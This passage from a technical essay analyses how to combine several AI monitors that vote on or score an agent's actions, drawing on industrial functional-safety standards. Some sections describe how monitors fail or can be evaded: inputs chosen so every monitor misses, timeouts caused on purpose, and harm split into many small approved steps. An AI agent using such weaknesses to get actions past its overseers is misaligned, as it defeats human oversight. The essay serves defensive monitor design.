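| 0% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 97 | 980 | 9,800 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 146 | 1,470 | 14,700 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 350 | 3,540 | 35,400 |

The base rate matters most. When danger is ten times rarer, the same extra false stops prevent a tenth as many misses.

Sharing more misses also favours 2oo3. Both arrangements miss more dangers, but 1oo2's advantage in catching them shrinks while it still makes all its extra false stops. Sharing more false stops favours 1oo2. If half of them are shared instead of a tenth, 2oo3 makes 507 false stops per 100,000 actions instead of 124, and the break-even falls from 1,470 to about 820.

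All these figures assume that a shared cause affects all three monitors. In the PDS method for plants, such a cause often affects only two. If the third monitor repeats only half of the errors that the other two share, 2oo3 misses 5.3% and falsely stops 0.22%, while 1oo2 stays the same. The break-even then drops to about 630. So for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it seems safer to assume the break-even is between several hundred and a few thousand than to rely on 1,470.

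### Scores have a threshold

The strength of the pipe determines a pressure transmitter's threshold, and a working transmitter seldom confuses a safe pressure with a dangerous one. Formulas for industrial plants therefore account for broken devices and leave the threshold out. Many AI monitors return a score, and a designer can reduce misses by stopping actions at a lower score, though this causes more false stops. Changing the first monitor's threshold may therefore achieve part of what adding a second monitor seems to achieve.

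To see how much, suppose that the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of dangerous actions follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. If the monitor stops everything above a threshold $t$, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, then

$$f = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad m = \Phi(t - d)$$

A monitor with $f$ = 1% and $m$ = 10% has $t$ = 2.33 and $d$ = 3.61. The last column of the next table is for that monitor with its threshold set so that it makes as many false stops as each vote.

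| Arrangement | False stop | Miss | One monitor at the same false-stop rate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 2oo2 | 0.11% | 17.3% | 29% |
| 2oo3 | 0.12% | 3.9% | 28% |

Adding a second monitor under 1oo2 cut misses from 10% to 2.7%, but lowering the first monitor's threshold would have achieved about half of that reduction. The 2oo3 vote compares much better with a single monitor, which would have to miss no more than 0.7% of dangerous actions at a false-stop rate of 1% to match it.

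A 1oo2 pair can also do worse than one monitor with a lower threshold. If the monitors share more than about 61% of their misses but only 10% of their false stops, the pair misses more than 6.3% of dangerous actions, which is more than the single monitor misses at the same false-stop rate. With the correlation of 0.56 measured for three leading language models, the pair would miss 6.0%, so the second monitor would be nearly useless unless the monitors shared their false stops as well.

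Each monitor in a panel also has a threshold. Suppose the monitors err independently and the designer sets their thresholds so that every arrangement stops 1% of harmless actions.

| Arrangement, at 1% false stops | Miss |
|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 2.3% |
| 2oo2 | 2.0% |
| Average of two scores | 0.28% |
| 2oo3 | 0.12% |
| Average of three scores | 0.004% |

1oo2 and 2oo2 are almost equally good once their thresholds are adjusted so that both make the same number of false stops, because two lenient monitors that can each stop an action perform about as well as two strict ones that must agree. They looked like opposites only at their original thresholds. Differences between voting rules compared at fixed thresholds may therefore come mostly from the thresholds.

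The smallest numbers in the table shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on the far tails of a curve that real scores may not follow. They also assume that the scores are independent. If the three scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group of actions, their average misses 1.8% of dangerous actions. At 0.78, the highest correlation between the scoring errors of two Claude models, it misses 5.7%. For real monitors, a designer has to plot each arrangement's misses against its false stops on labelled actions and compare the curves.

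### Why averaging beats voting, and when a vote is enough

A vote throws away how sure each monitor was. A score just below the threshold counts the same as a score of zero. The *likelihood ratio* keeps that information. For a set of scores $x$, it is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that stopping an action when $\Lambda$ exceeds some limit misses the fewest dangerous actions possible at a given false-stop rate. Zanolini lists Neyman–Pearson tests and plain averaging among the ways existing designs combine monitors.

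The costs determine the limit. If a miss costs $R$ false stops and an action is dangerous with probability $p$, allowing it costs $pR$ on average and stopping it costs $1-p$. Stopping is cheaper when $p/(1-p)$ is above $1/R$. These odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, so the rule is to stop when

$$\Lambda(x) > \frac{1-b}{bR}$$

If the monitors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. For the normal curves above, the logarithm of each monitor's ratio is $d\,x_i - d^2/2$. Adding these logarithms ranks actions in the same order as averaging the scores, so averaging is the best possible rule in that example.

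If the monitors return only allow or stop, a stop vote has a likelihood ratio of $(1-m)/f = 0.9/0.01 = 90$, and an allow vote has a ratio of $m/(1-f) = 0.1/0.99$, or about 0.1. With three independent monitors, the combined ratio is about 818 for two stop votes and one allow vote, and 0.92 for one stop vote and two allow votes. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, two stop votes justify a stop if a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false stop, but a single stop vote justifies a stop only if a miss is more than about 1,090 times as bad. So 2oo3 is the likelihood-ratio rule whenever the badness of a miss relative to a false stop is between those two values. The shared errors of the worked design raise the upper value to the 1,470 found earlier.

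Counting votes is the best rule for yes-or-no verdicts only if the monitors are equally good. Suppose a strong monitor misses 2% of dangerous actions and falsely stops 1% of safe ones, two weak monitors each miss 15% and falsely stop 5%, and all three err independently. If only the strong monitor votes to stop, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4, which justifies a stop when a miss is more than about 410 times as bad as a false stop. If only one weak monitor votes to stop, the ratio is 0.05, and a miss must be more than about 18,000 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the best rule is to stop if the strong monitor or both weak ones vote to stop. No MooN rule does that, but a weighted vote can, and Zanolini points out that weighted voting is optimal when failures are independent.

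Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence when monitors share errors, for example because they read the same false record. The designer then has to use test cases to estimate the ratio for each combination of verdicts, or count sources as in the payment study.

### When a monitor doesn't answer

Language models sometimes time out or return unreadable output. One missing verdict turns a 2oo3 vote into 1oo2 if the program counts it as a stop, and into 2oo2 if the program ignores it and still requires two stop votes.

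When two of the three verdicts are missing, counting them as votes to stop blocks every action. Ignoring them allows every action, because the remaining monitor can't supply the two votes needed to stop one. The program could instead change the voting rule as monitors drop out. With two left, either could stop the action (1oo2), and with one left, its verdict would decide. The program would block the action by default only if no monitor responded.

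In another variant, from Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas for industrial plants, faults detected by the devices' own diagnostics shut down the plant only when the remaining devices can no longer supply M votes. A 2oo3 group with one detected fault carries on as 2oo2, and a second detected fault shuts down the plant.

If each monitor independently fails to answer 1% of the time, the four policies have these average error rates:

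| Policy for a missing verdict in 2oo3 | Miss | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| Every monitor always answers | 3.85% | 0.124% |
| Count it as a stop | 3.82% | 0.206% |
| Ignore it and still require two stop votes | 4.28% | 0.124% |
| Change the vote to 1oo2, then 1oo1 | 3.82% | 0.177% |
| Plant rule: 2oo2, then stop | 4.25% | 0.153% |

Changing the vote looks like the best default. It has almost the same miss rate as counting every missing verdict as a stop, with fewer false stops. It also beats ignoring the missing verdict if a miss is more than about 115 times as bad as a false stop. The plant rule suits a plant because a known fault gets repaired within days. When a monitor gives no verdict, the first response should be to ask it again, which usually takes seconds.

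Shared outages and how the system handles them matter more than the choice between these policies. Monitors that run on the same provider's servers can all go down together, and voting doesn't help then. If an outage affects 0.1% of actions, blocking them adds about 100 false stops per 100,000 actions, nearly as many as 2oo3 produces in normal operation. Holding the actions until the monitors come back is less disruptive if the job can wait.

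Timeouts may also depend on the action. If monitors time out on 5% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones, a missing verdict is weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 5. Someone who can cause timeouts on purpose would benefit from any policy that ignores them. Zanolini's model allows for this by grouping monitors that never answer with those that reject the action, so a missing verdict never counts towards approval.

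### An adversary can choose the input

A plant calculation assumes that a transmitter's failure is unrelated to when the pressure rises. That assumption does not hold when someone is trying to get a dangerous action approved. As Zanolini puts it, an attacker who chooses the proposal also chooses which monitors fail, among those within reach. An average miss rate then has little meaning, because the attacker will not pick an average action.

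Suppose that 5% of dangerous actions come from someone who reliably finds cases that all three monitors miss. The 2oo3 vote then misses

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0385 \approx 8.7\%$$

The 5% is a floor, as with a false record that every monitor reads.

Engineers respond by treating accidents and attacks separately. Under IEC's draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508, designers must consider malevolent actions when they analyse hazards, but separate security standards cover protection against them. For monitors, this would mean using shared-error rates for accidents and, for attacks, lists of joint failures like those in the payment study. This division is reasonable, but such lists cover only attacks that someone has thought of.

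### Harm can build up over many steps

An agent could make 200 payments of $50, each well within what a monitor would allow. Even a monitor that judged each payment correctly might approve all 200. Having several monitors vote on each payment doesn't help, because they aren't wrong about any single payment.

Control engineers know this problem from machines that respond slowly. When the danger depends on the state a system has reached, *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, advises against limiting only the current output. It recommends limits that keep the whole system in a region from which it can still return to safety. The full text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For the payments, such a limit could be a cap on the day's total. A cap of $2,000 would stop the agent after 40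 payments, even if the monitors approved another.

TR 5469 also warns that simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that the system behaves like the limiter and becomes pointless. A daily cap would likewise block an honest bulk payment.

A monitor can also add up evidence over a session. If each of 20 steps has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, no step would justify a stop on its own. But if the steps are independent pieces of evidence, their combined ratio is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. If one session in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is then about 77%. In practice, the steps of one job are related, so the evidence grows more slowly, and some of the harm may have been done by the time it is strong enough to justify a stop.

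### Stopping can do damage

The break-even rule uses the average damage from a false stop, and a few very damaging ones can dominate that average. If one false stop in 1,000 does as much damage as a miss, a miss does at most 1,000 times the damage of an average false stop. That is below the break-even ratio of 1,470, so 2oo3 beats 1oo2 however damaging a miss is.

For systems already in motion, TR 5469 aims to keep a safe state reachable when the detector intervenes. The fallback can be simply switching the power off, or a second controller that continues cautiously. An agent replacing a server could have its whole plan checked before it shuts down the old one, with a tested rollback in case a later step is blocked.

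Another approach is to act earlier and more gently. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. An emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, but this is costly and disruptive. The AI system estimates how fast the gas is leaking and forecasts how it will spread, so that operators can take milder measures before a shutdown becomes necessary. If the forecast is wrong, the conventional shutdown system still works.

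It is not completely separate, though, because both systems use the same hydrogen sensors. A sensor that reads too low could distort the forecast and delay the shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues tested their models on an open dataset of gas releases in a channel, not on a ship.

For a coding agent, a milder measure might be to back up the data before a doubtful deletion and then let the deletion run. This makes misses less harmful, though not less frequent, and the choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3 then matters less.

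### Where the standards stand

TR 5469 is guidance and contains no binding requirements. It describes three ways to build a safe system around a machine-learning component:

- a backup without AI, which takes over when a detector finds a problem;
- a supervisor that keeps the component's actions within safe limits;
- several machine-learning components whose outputs go to a voter.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a set of slides on the draft, presented voting as the option when there is neither a backup nor safe limits. The published report drops that order, so designers may combine the three or use only one. The earlier order still seems sensible where a fixed program can check the facts, as in the payment study.

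TR 5469 recommends adding diversity to redundancy, for example through different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors or types of AI. It also recommends arguing that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, using simulations to demonstrate this. That is hard to demonstrate, because simulations only put an upper limit on how often joint misses occur, even if thousands of simulated dangers produce none.

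The report's description of N-version programming is also too optimistic, given the results from the 27 programs. It suggests that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. The report leaves open whether measures of diversity help in choosing a panel's members, and the studies of language models have since supported that doubt.

One railway proposal follows the advice on different types of AI. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a driverless freight train with two channels that look for obstacles, where a report from either one is enough to stop the train. The researchers call this 2oo2, but it is 1oo2 by the convention used here, which counts votes to stop. They concluded that a single machine-learning channel could not reach the required safety integrity level, and they prefer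 the second channel to use conventional image processing. They suggest two differently trained neural networks as an alternative, but the evidence on correlated errors makes this a weaker choice.

Binding rules are still being developed. ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The German standards body DIN says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. A language model that monitors an agent would presumably fall under the first set of requirements and a rule program under the second. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still found no finished standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems.

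The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that specification. It uses three classes of software technology. Flehmig and colleagues explain that the class depends on whether existing safety methods can cover the development and review of an AI system fully (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III). Under IEC's draft scope, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms only together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. For class III, the draft scope mentions only the hardware that runs the algorithm. Large language models probably belong in class III. If so, a panel of them could not earn a safety integrity level, however well it performed in tests.

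In the new edition, IEC has also added requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions to Part 2, which covers hardware. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the edition as expected in early 2027.

Carmakers may get more specific rules. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that experts from China and the United States are jointly leading a new international project on AI safety in cars, which is to cover several kinds of redundancy. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving, which the project would divide among a car's AI subsystems. By comparison, if the 2oo3 panel in the worked design checked 100 actions an hour, it would let a dangerous one through about every 260 hours.
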